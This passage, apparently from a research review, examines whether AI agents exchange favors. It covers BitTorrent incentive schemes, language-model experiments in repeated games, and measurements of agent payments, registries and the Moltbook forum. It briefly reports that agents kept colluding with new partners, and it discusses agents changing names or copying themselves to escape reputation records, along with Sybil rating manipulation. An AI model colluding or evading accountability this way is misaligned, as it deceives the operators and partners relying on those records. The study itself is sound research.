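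A calculates B's score by multiplying two ratios: what A has received from the intermediary divided by what A has given it, and what B has given the intermediary divided by what B has received from it. Both ratios also count data that peers exchanged on the intermediary's recommendation. Suppose A has received 30 megabytes from the intermediary and given it 20, while B has given it 10 and received 20. B's score is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is below the suggested minimum of 0.9, so A refuses. With several intermediaries, A averages the scores.

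A newcomer needs only a few dozen encounters to learn which intermediaries are widely known. After that, its favors are returned much sooner than under direct exchange. A peer that uploads through ten intermediaries will meet about eight of them again within a few hundred encounters, but it might need tens of thousands to meet the peer it helped.

Piatek and colleagues don't claim that their system stops every attack. An intermediary could issue false receipts, but it would first have to become popular by helping many peers. In a test with 100 computers, the system reduced the median download time from 972 to 766 seconds. That gain came from knowing which peers had been fast before, so the test doesn't show whether people would upload more.

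### Sites that enforce a ratio

Private BitTorrent sites track how much each member uploads and downloads, and can ban members whose upload-to-download ratio is too low. *BarterCast* (Meulpolder, 2008) calls this a very strong incentive. *How to survive and thrive in a private bittorrent community* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports that sites with such a rule have many more *seeders* (peers that have the complete file and only upload) per downloader than sites without one. The true figures may be higher, since *Inaccuracy in Private BitTorrent Measurements* finds that most published ratios of seeders to downloaders are at least 16–45% too low.

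Jia and colleagues also found severe side effects. One difficulty is that every byte one member uploads is a byte another downloads, so the ratio for the whole site is always 1 unless the site creates extra credit. If some members upload more than they download, others must fall below 1, however willing they are to upload. When many seeders compete for a few downloaders, a member can stay online all day and earn almost no credit. A fixed quota for AI agents would have the same flaw, because an agent whose idle processors nobody needed could not earn the right to ask for help.

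Quotas can also reward quantity over quality. Adar and Huberman recall older bulletin-board services that required users to upload something before they could download. Some users uploaded their own bad artwork or randomly generated text.

### Strangers and changed names

Azureus, a BitTorrent client, was less likely to give its random uploads to a peer that had taken more than it gave, but the peer could escape that record by disconnecting and returning with a new identifier. A program can prevent this by remembering internet addresses, though that would work less well against an operator of AI agents who can rent machines with new addresses.

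In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) looked for a policy towards strangers that would work even if players could take new names whenever they liked. In their simulations, as in the earlier examples, a player gains 7 from receiving a favor and loses 1 from doing one. Every player asks for one favor and receives one request per round, so full cooperation earns each player 6 per round. At first, a third of the players always help and a third never do. The rest are reciprocators, which are more likely to help players that have given a lot relative to what they took. Players gradually switch to strategies that earn more.

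When reciprocators remembered only their own dealings, players earned an average of 3.7 per round in a population of 60 but 0.5 in a population of 120, because the same partners met too rarely. With a shared record, cooperation reached the maximum at any population size. False reports destroyed this cooperation, but scoring players by maximum flow, as described earlier, largely restored it.

Feldman and colleagues then let players that never helped others change their names after every transaction. If reciprocators helped every stranger, cooperation failed completely. Refusing every stranger worked when players shared a record, but when each had only its own memory, the refusals kept reciprocators from ever starting to cooperate with each other.

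Their solution is to treat strangers according to how earlier strangers behaved. A player helps a stranger with a probability equal to the number of favors strangers have recently done divided by the number they have received. After each favor, the player rescales the two numbers to add up to 10, so older favors count for less. If both numbers start at 5, the player helps every stranger at first. If strangers then receive five favors and do none, the probability falls to 0.45. After ten favors it is 0.24, and a single favor from a stranger then raises it to 0.36.

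With a shared record, this adaptive policy worked as well as refusing all strangers, as long as fewer than about 10% of the players left each round. With private memories, it worked much better than refusing them all. In Friedman and Resnick's theory, newcomers are always at a disadvantage because anyone can take a new name for free. Under the adaptive policy, they are at a disadvantage mainly when other strangers have been cheating. The policy can still be unfair to honest newcomers. An operator could exploit it to keep competitors out, by taking favors under one new name after another until established players stopped helping strangers.

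Feldman and colleagues also simulated players that earned a good record and then began to cheat. Cooperation collapsed when the record was permanent but survived when players counted only recent behavior. Forgetting old ratings helps cheats recover in Cairn, but in this simulation it meant that players had to keep doing favors to stay in good standing.

### Checking a block and checking an answer

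A BitTorrent program can detect a bad block soon after it arrives, because the torrent file contains a fingerprint for each block. Blocks are typically 64 to 512 kilobytes. A cautious peer can also refuse to send a partner a second block until it gets one back. A free rider would then get at most one block from each peer. Piatek and colleagues point out in their 2008 paper that this is rarely enough for a whole file, because most files have thousands of blocks and most swarms have no more than a few hundred peers.

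Two peers in a swarm can continually need blocks from each other, so they need far less patience to cooperate than an agent that needs a data feed only once a month.

Fingerprints can verify a file because somebody already has the correct copy. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* contrasts a search for a known file with a request to analyze a dataset and write a report. Nobody can publish the fingerprint of a report that does not yet exist, and the agent that receives the report may not discover an error until much later.

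Of the favors agents can exchange, processor time is the most like bandwidth. An agent can lend it a minute at a time, and the borrower can check the results by repeating a few of the calculations. A data feed also arrives in small pieces, but its errors may be hard to notice. If agents ranked their partners only by how much data they sent, as BitTorrent does, they would reward a partner for sending bad data quickly.

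## Experiments with language-model agents in repeated games

File-sharing programs exchanged favors by rules their designers wrote, but a language-model agent decides for itself whether to grant each request. Researchers have therefore had models play repeated games for points to find out when they cooperate.

A model may cooperate because it expects that defecting would lose it more later than it would gain now, as the theory assumes. It may also cooperate because its developers trained it to be agreeable, or because it recognizes a textbook game and repeats the textbook's answer. An agreeable agent helps even partners who could not punish it, which makes it easy to exploit. An agent that relies on recognition may stop cooperating when the same problem is framed as a request for processor time.

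### Six models in four games

*CoopEval*, from April 2026, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 3 while the cooperator got 0. The other games were:

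- a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers name a price and each gains by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player invests and the other can keep all the returns
- a public goods game, in which three players can contribute to a pool that benefits everyone

The models played each game once, and then again under several mechanisms that can support cooperation. Under repetition, they kept the same partner, had an 80% chance of another round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they got a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. A longer version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, and its choice depended on which other players had also used it. Under contracts, they could agree on binding payments that depended on what each player did.

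The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means that everyone defected and 100% that everyone cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced the others.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
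| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, longer record | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Agreeableness cannot explain much of this. Without a mechanism, the newer models defected nearly always, while GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Something about repetition made the newer models cooperate. They mostly cited their own payoff and equilibrium, though a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. The prompts did not name the games and labeled the actions neutrally, but a model can still recognize a prisoner's dilemma from its payoffs. The models did best in that game, and *CoopEval* suggests that the game's frequency in training data may be one reason.

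Repetition achieved only 59%, although the discount factor of 0.8 was high enough to sustain full cooperation. Given the payoffs, a trigger strategy needs a discount factor of only 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. Some of the loss arose because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and public goods game. Mediation and contracts did better, but they need a third party, such as an escrow service, to carry out the agreement.

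Cooperation was much lower when partners changed. *CoopEval* suggests that a few uncooperative players may have spoiled the exchange for everyone, much as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory. The longer record should help in principle, but it did no better than the short one. The difference between 32% and 23% is within the margin of error.

The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Every player lacks a record in the first round, so this may only mean that cooperation declined as the game went on. But if agents in a real market did favor partners without a record, even honest agents with good reputations would gain by changing names.

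### When another round becomes less likely

If incentives drive cooperation, it should break down when another round becomes too unlikely. *CoopEval* tried continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma and found that they made no difference under repetition. The theory predicts this because all three are above 0.5, the threshold below which cooperation should break down, so the result cannot distinguish incentives from habit. Under reputation, the models cooperated more when another round was *less* likely, which incentives do not explain.

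*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) raised the chance that a game would end after each round from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. A Gemini model became less forgiving at 25% and always defected at 75%, as the theory predicts when another round is so unlikely. An OpenAI model, by contrast, became more forgiving at 25% and always cooperated at 75%. The prospect of future rounds can't explain its cooperation, which more likely came from training to be agreeable.

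Small open models also seem to cooperate for other reasons. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of Falcon, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama with people. People cooperated considerably more with a fixed partner than with changing partners. Most of the models either cooperated at a high rate in both conditions or cooperated more when partners changed, even though a changing partner is harder to punish.

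Results from older models are a poor guide to newer ones. An early study, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025), tested models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in two-player games. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), the models did well in games that reward self-interest but less well when they had to coordinate. *CoopEval* cites another study in which models of that period were unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma compared with people. By contrast, when partners changed, the newer models in *CoopEval* defected against 80–100% of those who had defected in the previous round.

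Models from the same period can differ in how much they cooperate. Horibe and Toyokawa, in *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model*, cite earlier research in which cooperation evolved among Claude agents but not among Gemini or GPT-4o agents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports that cooperation varies across providers and generations. An operator therefore cannot assume that an agent will behave the same way after a model update.

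A high rate of cooperation is hard to interpret if the model has not been told when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found cooperation rates of 89–95% through round 15 of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts did not mention the game's last possible round, so the models had no reason to rule out further rounds, and cooperation may have been in their interest. An earlier version of the paper had described this limit as known, in which case selfish players would defect throughout.

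### Gossip among agents that never meet again

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to incentives created by gossip. In each round, one agent could give up an amount c so that another received b. The two never met again, but the giver became a receiver in its next round. If everyone hears about refusals and punishes them, giving is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least c/b. Without gossip, a selfish agent should never give.

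In the version with gossip, the receiver sent everyone a message about what the giver had done, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Zhu and colleagues told each agent to pursue its own long-term interest and used a discount factor of 0.99. Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 8% of the time, and the other six models never gave anything. With gossip, all eight models gave at least 60% of the time, and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always gave.

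The four reasoning models, which included o4-mini and Kimi-K2, mostly refused to give when the game had a known last round, even though the agents could still gossip. They also gave more when the discount factor was higher. This is good evidence that they responded to incentives, and that gossip didn't raise their cooperation simply because praise and criticism suggested they ought to be generous. Some of the chat models kept giving in the game with a known end, which suggests agreeableness.

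The wording of the gossip affected cooperation more than an explicit description of the equilibrium did, though the description helped some weaker models. When Zhu and colleagues replaced messages with a single 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed on which digit meant good. Several models still did worse with an agreed code than with full messages. An agent platform that publishes only a score may therefore get less cooperation than one that also publishes reasons.

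Agents gradually stopped helping a player that always refused. Zhu and colleagues also added two cheats that praised each other and spread false criticism of honest agents. Most models still earned more than the cheats, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. This is only a mild test of Sybil identities, since one operator could easily create far more than two.

### Planning for a particular equilibrium

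Even agents that respond to incentives may fail to cooperate if they expect different equilibria. Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (March 2026) tested whether two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B could follow a cooperative plan described in their prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan was to cooperate, punish a defection for three rounds and then forgive. The prompt also told each agent to expect its partner to follow the plan. The other four games included one about product quality and one about price promotions. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after each round.

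Kang compared three ways of using the same model. In the first, the model chose an action without reasoning. In the second, it predicted its partner's next move before choosing. In the third, it used the history to guess which of several listed strategies its partner was following, and a planning procedure then simulated future rounds to find the best response.

In rounds 190 to 200, agents without the planning procedure followed the cooperative plan 0% of the time in every game, and agents with it did so at least 99.5% of the time. This model had to work out the later consequences of its choices to cooperate, and neither an agreeable character nor familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma was enough.

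However, Kang's prompt named the equilibrium, which solved the "missing choreographer" problem for the agents, and both agents used the same model and the same list of strategies. So the result shows that such agents can carry out a plan, but not that strangers would find one. Agents also need a reasonable idea of what favors are worth. When they had to learn their own payoffs from noisy results, agents with the planning procedure followed the plan only 73–79% of the time.

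### Reputation rules that agents invent

Agents trained from scratch cannot have learned game theory from textbooks or learned to please users. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of ten such agents by trial and error. In each step, random pairs played a game in which one agent could give up 0.3 to give the other 0.5. The agents learned how to rate each other and how to act on the ratings, and they shared these ratings with their neighbors in a network.

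Cooperation emerged and was highest in networks where a few hubs had many links and the other agents, the leaves, had few. Hubs tended to defect after both sides had cooperated and to cooperate after both had defected. Leaves always cooperated except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. These rules are almost the reverse of a trigger strategy, so a population can apparently sustain favors by rules that economists would be unlikely to propose. Such rules could make it hard for an outside agent to know how to earn a good rating.

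Song and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Cooperation fell significantly without shared ratings. Cooperation did not emerge when agents could no longer update ratings from their own experience, because their gossip was no longer based on anything they had observed.

The training rewarded agents for their payoffs but also pushed their ratings toward the average of their neighbors' ratings, so incentives alone did not produce the shared rules. The network carried only ratings, and any agent could meet any other. Hubs received ratings from more neighbors than leaves did, but comparing the two doesn't show how an agent treats partners when it has many.

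### How to separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish the possible causes of cooperation by changing one feature of a game at a time:

| Change to the game | Cooperation from incentives | Cooperation from agreeableness | Cooperation from recognizing the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another round becomes too unlikely to deter defection | Stops | Continues | May continue out of habit |
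| The partner is known to cooperate whatever happens | Stops | Continues | May continue as tit-for-tat |
| The same incentives appear in an unfamiliar story with new numbers | Continues | Continues | May stop |

Several studies make parts of this comparison. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares games that end at random with games of known length. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses 13 fixed strategies as opponents, including one that always cooperates. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) keeps the payoffs the same and varies the model's persona, its memory format and the description of the game, but every game lasts ten rounds.

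The amount of memory also needs to stay the same across treatments. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall reduces cooperative intent, based on tests of seven open models in games with a 99% chance of another round. A model might cooperate less simply because it has a longer history to read.

### The missing test of interchangeable partners

No published experiment appears to vary how interchangeable partners are, or to let language-model agents choose to reset or copy themselves. Çelebi's cooperation bound and the theory of cheap pseudonyms therefore remain untested on these agents.

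Some network experiments come close. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), eight agents running small models can drop partners and add new ones, but the payoffs are the same in all conditions. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a player earns 7 from each neighbor when both cooperate, so a tenth partner is worth as much as the first, unlike in Çelebi's model of substitutable favors. Players also make a single choice that applies to all their neighbors, so they can't refuse only the partner that refused them.

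In other experiments, researchers tell models that they are playing against copies of themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 contributed to a shared pool. Telling them that the other player was the same model, rather than "another AI agent", changed their contributions in five or six of nine prompt combinations. In the two-player games, most models that were told they faced a copy contributed less when the prompt stressed the common good and more when it stressed self-interest. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* mentions a preprint reporting that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. But an agent that learns it faces a copy is in a different position from one that can create copies to replace its partners.

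In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) found that pairs of agents stopped colluding when both lost their memories, but that an agent that kept its memory often continued its old behavior with a new partner.

A direct test of the cooperation bound could use Çelebi's model with values that suit a short experiment. Suppose each agent needs one favor per round, each partner can help half the time, and there is a 90% chance of another round. A favor is worth 7 and costs 1. Agents see only their own dealings, so enforcement is bilateral. In one treatment, each partner provides a different kind of favor, and an agent is equally likely to need each kind. In the other, any partner can do any favor. The table shows what one relationship is worth in future benefits, calculated from the model:

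| Partners per agent | Each partner provides a different favor | Any partner can do any favor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

An agent that follows its incentives should grant a request when this number is above 1. It should therefore help in every case except when it has six interchangeable partners, while an agreeable agent would help in all four cases. A model is unlikely to have memorized the answer, because this is not a standard textbook game. The experimenter would also need to describe the game in an unfamiliar way and check that the model understands how often its other partners can help.

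A test of identity resets could let agents take a new name after any round, either for free or for a fee. If new names are free, agents should learn over many games to make newcomers wait or pay before helping them. If the fee is higher than the cost of a favor, agents should keep their names and newcomers should get help immediately.

To test the effect of copying, experimenters could give an agent extra instances of itself that help it without needing favors in return, each able to help half the time. With the values above and an outside partner that has no one else to ask, the relationship with that partner is still worth 3.4 to an agent with two copies. With three copies it is worth −0.6, so an agent that follows its incentives should stop helping the partner when it gets the third copy.

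## What has been measured in live agent registries and markets

Outside the laboratory, AI agents can already pay for a single request, register a public name, collect ratings under that name and hire each other. It is harder to find out how much of this they do. On June 30, 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched OKX.AI, a marketplace where agents can hire and pay one another, built on OKX technology that gives them digital wallets and lasting identities. OKX's marketing chief said that commerce between agents could become a trillion-dollar market within five years, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Google DeepMind researchers had also predicted a vast agent economy, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025).

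Launches and forecasts are not evidence of use. But agents that pay or register on public blockchains leave records that anyone can analyze.

### Payments for single requests

Card fees rule out very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites the payment processor Stripe, whose standard US fee of 2.9% plus $0.30 is about 30 times the price of a one-cent request. The x402 protocol avoids such fees by using digital tokens worth a dollar each. When an agent requests a paid resource, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent signs an authorization to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and covers the network fee.

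x402 has far more traffic than the rival protocols from Google, Visa, and a partnership of Stripe and Tempo Labs. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a count of about 130 million payments by May 2026.

Most of these payments are not trade between independent agents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyzed 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They grouped wallets that had the same funder or improbably similar addresses, then checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the sender's group.

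| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21% | 54% |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same group, but some money leaves it | 64% | 17% |
| Unattributed: no known link between payer and recipient | 15% | 29% |

In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of each other. Operators can gain from such payments because public indexes rank services by number of payments, and the payments cost operators little because facilitators cover the fees. When the largest facilitator introduced a fee on January 1, 2026, payments fell by about 684,000 a day, though some operators were also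 winding down their campaigns that month.

A shared funder doesn't prove that one operator controls all the wallets, since a company that manages wallets for its customers may fund them all from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore call only the first type manufactured. If groups with just one sign of a link aren't counted as linked, the first two types make up 72% of payments instead of 85%.

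Genuine trade is much smaller than the total, but the exact amount is unknown. Only $187,861, or about $670 a day, demonstrably reached services in the main public catalog from payers with no known link to them. The upper limit is $20.3 million, the amount that Ling and colleagues could not show to be fictitious. The catalog is also less varied than it looks, because its 25,163 listings on Base lead to only 811 recipients. Of those, 249 have ever earned $10 or more.

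Ling and colleagues also used the payments to measure how much agents buy from each other. Reciprocity was 0.025, on a scale where 0 is what random links would produce and 1 means that every payer is also paid by those it pays. The network consists mostly of separate stars, each with many payers around one recipient. A star contains no triangles, so it has none of the links between agents with a common partner that Jackson and colleagues' theory relies on.

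This means that few pairs of wallets both buy from and sell to each other, and only such pairs could exchange favors instead of paying. A seller still reciprocates a payment by providing the service.

Some payers appear to be lasting customers. Across the whole network, 73% of payers were active on only one day. Among payers of catalog services with no known operator group behind them, only 6% were active on just one day, and half stayed active for at least 16 days. These figures don't show whether a payer kept returning to the same seller.

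### Names and ratings

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of agents. The first registry opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and others followed within days on BNB Smart Chain and Base. An operator registers a name and can attach a file that describes what the agent does. Any account can then rate the agent, except those of its owner and authorized operators. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines all three registries up to May 13, 2026, when they contained 173,473 agents.

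| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

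The percentages in the second row correspond to only about 12,000 agents. Even that number may be too high, because the paper's classification requires only that an agent's file declare a service, although the abstract calls the services live. More than half of the names on Ethereum had no file at all. Operators registered almost half of Ethereum's names in batches of up to 182, which shows how easily one operator can obtain many names. Some batches may be harmless, since several platforms register names for their users.

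The descriptions are highly repetitive. Of the about 98,700 agents with a usable description, 77% were covered by 50 texts. On BNB Smart Chain, two templates covered 85% of such agents, most of which advertised trading. If the descriptions are accurate, many of these agents are close substitutes, which is the case where Çelebi's cooperation bound applies. Without a reliable shared record, an agent could then keep only a few of them as partners.

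The registries do not yet provide a reliable record of agents' past conduct. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind x402 uses. Reviewers also use incompatible scales. Some rate agents out of 5, others rate them out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars.

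A simple average of such ratings is easy to manipulate because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0. Even if the registry allowed only scores from 0 to 100, a single top rating, which an operator could buy for a quarter of a cent on Base, would lift the median agent to 90.

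The standard warns against averaging everyone's ratings. Users are meant to choose which reviewers to count, but to do that they need to know which reviewers are independent.

Agents also have little at stake so far. On Base, the median agent in the study's payment data had received only $0.70 through x402. Even an honest bad rating can't deter cheating much if an agent has so little business to lose.

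### How reviewers end up on the Sybil list

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* identifies suspicious reviewers by tracing who first sent each account the tokens it needs for network fees. If account A first funded B and B first funded C, B and C belong to the same group. An account that funded reviewers on two blockchains also links those reviewers. The rule ignores funding from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, because unrelated people may use the same one.

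The behavior of the largest groups supports the suspicion. Their accounts reviewed many agents one after another, reusing the same scores and labels. According to the study, this pattern is more typical of automated reputation building than of independent reviews.

However, a shared first funder can link strangers, because two people who withdraw their first tokens from the same exchange may receive them from the same account. Ling and colleagues therefore did not let exchange accounts merge groups, whereas the rule for reviewers, as described, excludes only smart contracts. A company that openly rates thousands of agents from accounts it funds itself would also look like a Sybil attacker.

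Self-promotion does not seem to explain all the flagged ratings. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Operators may have been attacking competitors, or some flagged reviewers may have been strict.

The method can also miss Sybil identities, because an operator can fund each account from a different source. The true shares could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table. The percentage for BNB Smart Chain is based on only 76 reviewers, 45 of whom were flagged.

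Even a name with genuine ratings may have changed owners, because each ERC-8004 name is a transferable NFT. When a name is transferred, its ratings stay with it, but the registry clears the account that receives the agent's payments. In the best-documented transfers, platforms were distributing new names. An account associated with the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 names to different addresses. These transfers do not show that good reputations are being traded, but the registry would permit it.

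### Agents that swap books

In Anthropic's experiment *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, employees from six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away. They chatted for about five minutes with Claude, Anthropic's model, about what they liked to read. An agent running on Claude then negotiated for each of them on an open trading floor.

The employees also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. The agent's ranking put a pair of books in the same order as the employee's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The market fell short of the best possible result mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

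Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's results depended more on its model than on its instructions.

An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, had a similar result. Agents traded employees' belongings, and in two of the four versions each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller, less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got better deals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

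The folk theorem allows very lopsided arrangements for exchanging favors. If bargaining skill decides which arrangement the agents settle on, an operator with a weaker model may grant more favors than it receives, and better instructions may not help much.

Neither experiment tests whether the threat of losing future favors sustains cooperation. In Project Swap, each person had one book to trade, so an agent that broke a deal would have had no later trades to lose. The reruns restarted the same market instead of continuing it. A test of that threat would bring the same agents back every week with new books and let an agent take a book now in exchange for promising one later.

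Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat each other as separate, long-lived peers with their own goals. Partners in favor exchange are peers of this kind, so a test of favor exchange might expose this weakness.

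### Reciprocity on Moltbook

Moltbook is a public forum where agents write posts, comment and vote. It had more than two million registered agents when *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) described it. Commenting on another agent's post is a very small favor, which that agent can return by commenting back.

Press reports put the rate of reciprocity on Moltbook at 3.8%, compared with 10–30% among people, but it is unclear where these figures come from. A raw rate is also hard to interpret. If thousands of agents comment on posts by a few popular ones, the popular agents cannot answer them all, and reciprocity will be low even if everyone else returns every comment.

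*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forum with randomly rewired networks in which every agent keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing links. Moltbook has less reciprocity than these random networks. Connected groups of three agents are also generally rarer than in the random networks, which suggests that few pairs share a partner who could react to a refusal.

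*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) looks for repeated mutual exchange and long conversations, and finds that engagement is fast but shallow. Many messages are copies or follow templates.

Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, object that comparing agents' networks with people's isn't very useful, because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. This is a fair objection to the press figures, but a weaker one to the comparison with rewired networks, which doesn't involve human networks.

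*Structural Divergence* treats Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI because people design the agents and write their prompts. Low reciprocity on the forum may simply mean that few operators told their agents to remember who had answered them.

A more basic limitation is that an agent saves its operator only a fraction of a cent by leaving a comment unanswered, and the other agent may lose nothing of value. Moltbook comments are therefore weak evidence of whether agents would return a favor as large as an hour of processor time.

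Some Moltbook agents offer more substantial help. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by how often they fall on the shortest path between other agents. According to their profiles, one of the top agents helps others connect securely, and another makes the platform easier to use. The ranking also includes TipJarBot, which is for tipping agents in a token called MOLT.

### Has payment replaced favors?

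None of these studies shows agents with different operators repeatedly doing each other unpaid favors that take substantial effort. The x402 data cover only payments, the registries mostly contain ratings without evidence of any dealings, and the exchanges on Moltbook take almost no effort.

The payments that demonstrably reach independent services are too small to establish that payment has replaced favors. Many agents probably get their computing power and data through accounts their operators already pay for, so they need neither favors nor x402.

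Agents with different operators may also still rarely deal with each other. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes a swarm of agents that organized itself under a single owner, and presents routine dealings between the agents of different people and organizations as the next stage.

Unpaid exchange could already exist without appearing in these studies. If two firms' agents lend each other processor time under a private arrangement, no blockchain records it. Agents that normally pay could also become harder to observe as they come to trust each other. If two agents that regularly buy from each other started keeping a running balance and paying only the difference once a month, their recorded payments would fall even if they helped each other just as often. To detect such exchange, researchers would need both operators' logs, showing which requests each agent received, whether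 it could help, whether it did, and how its partner responded the next time.
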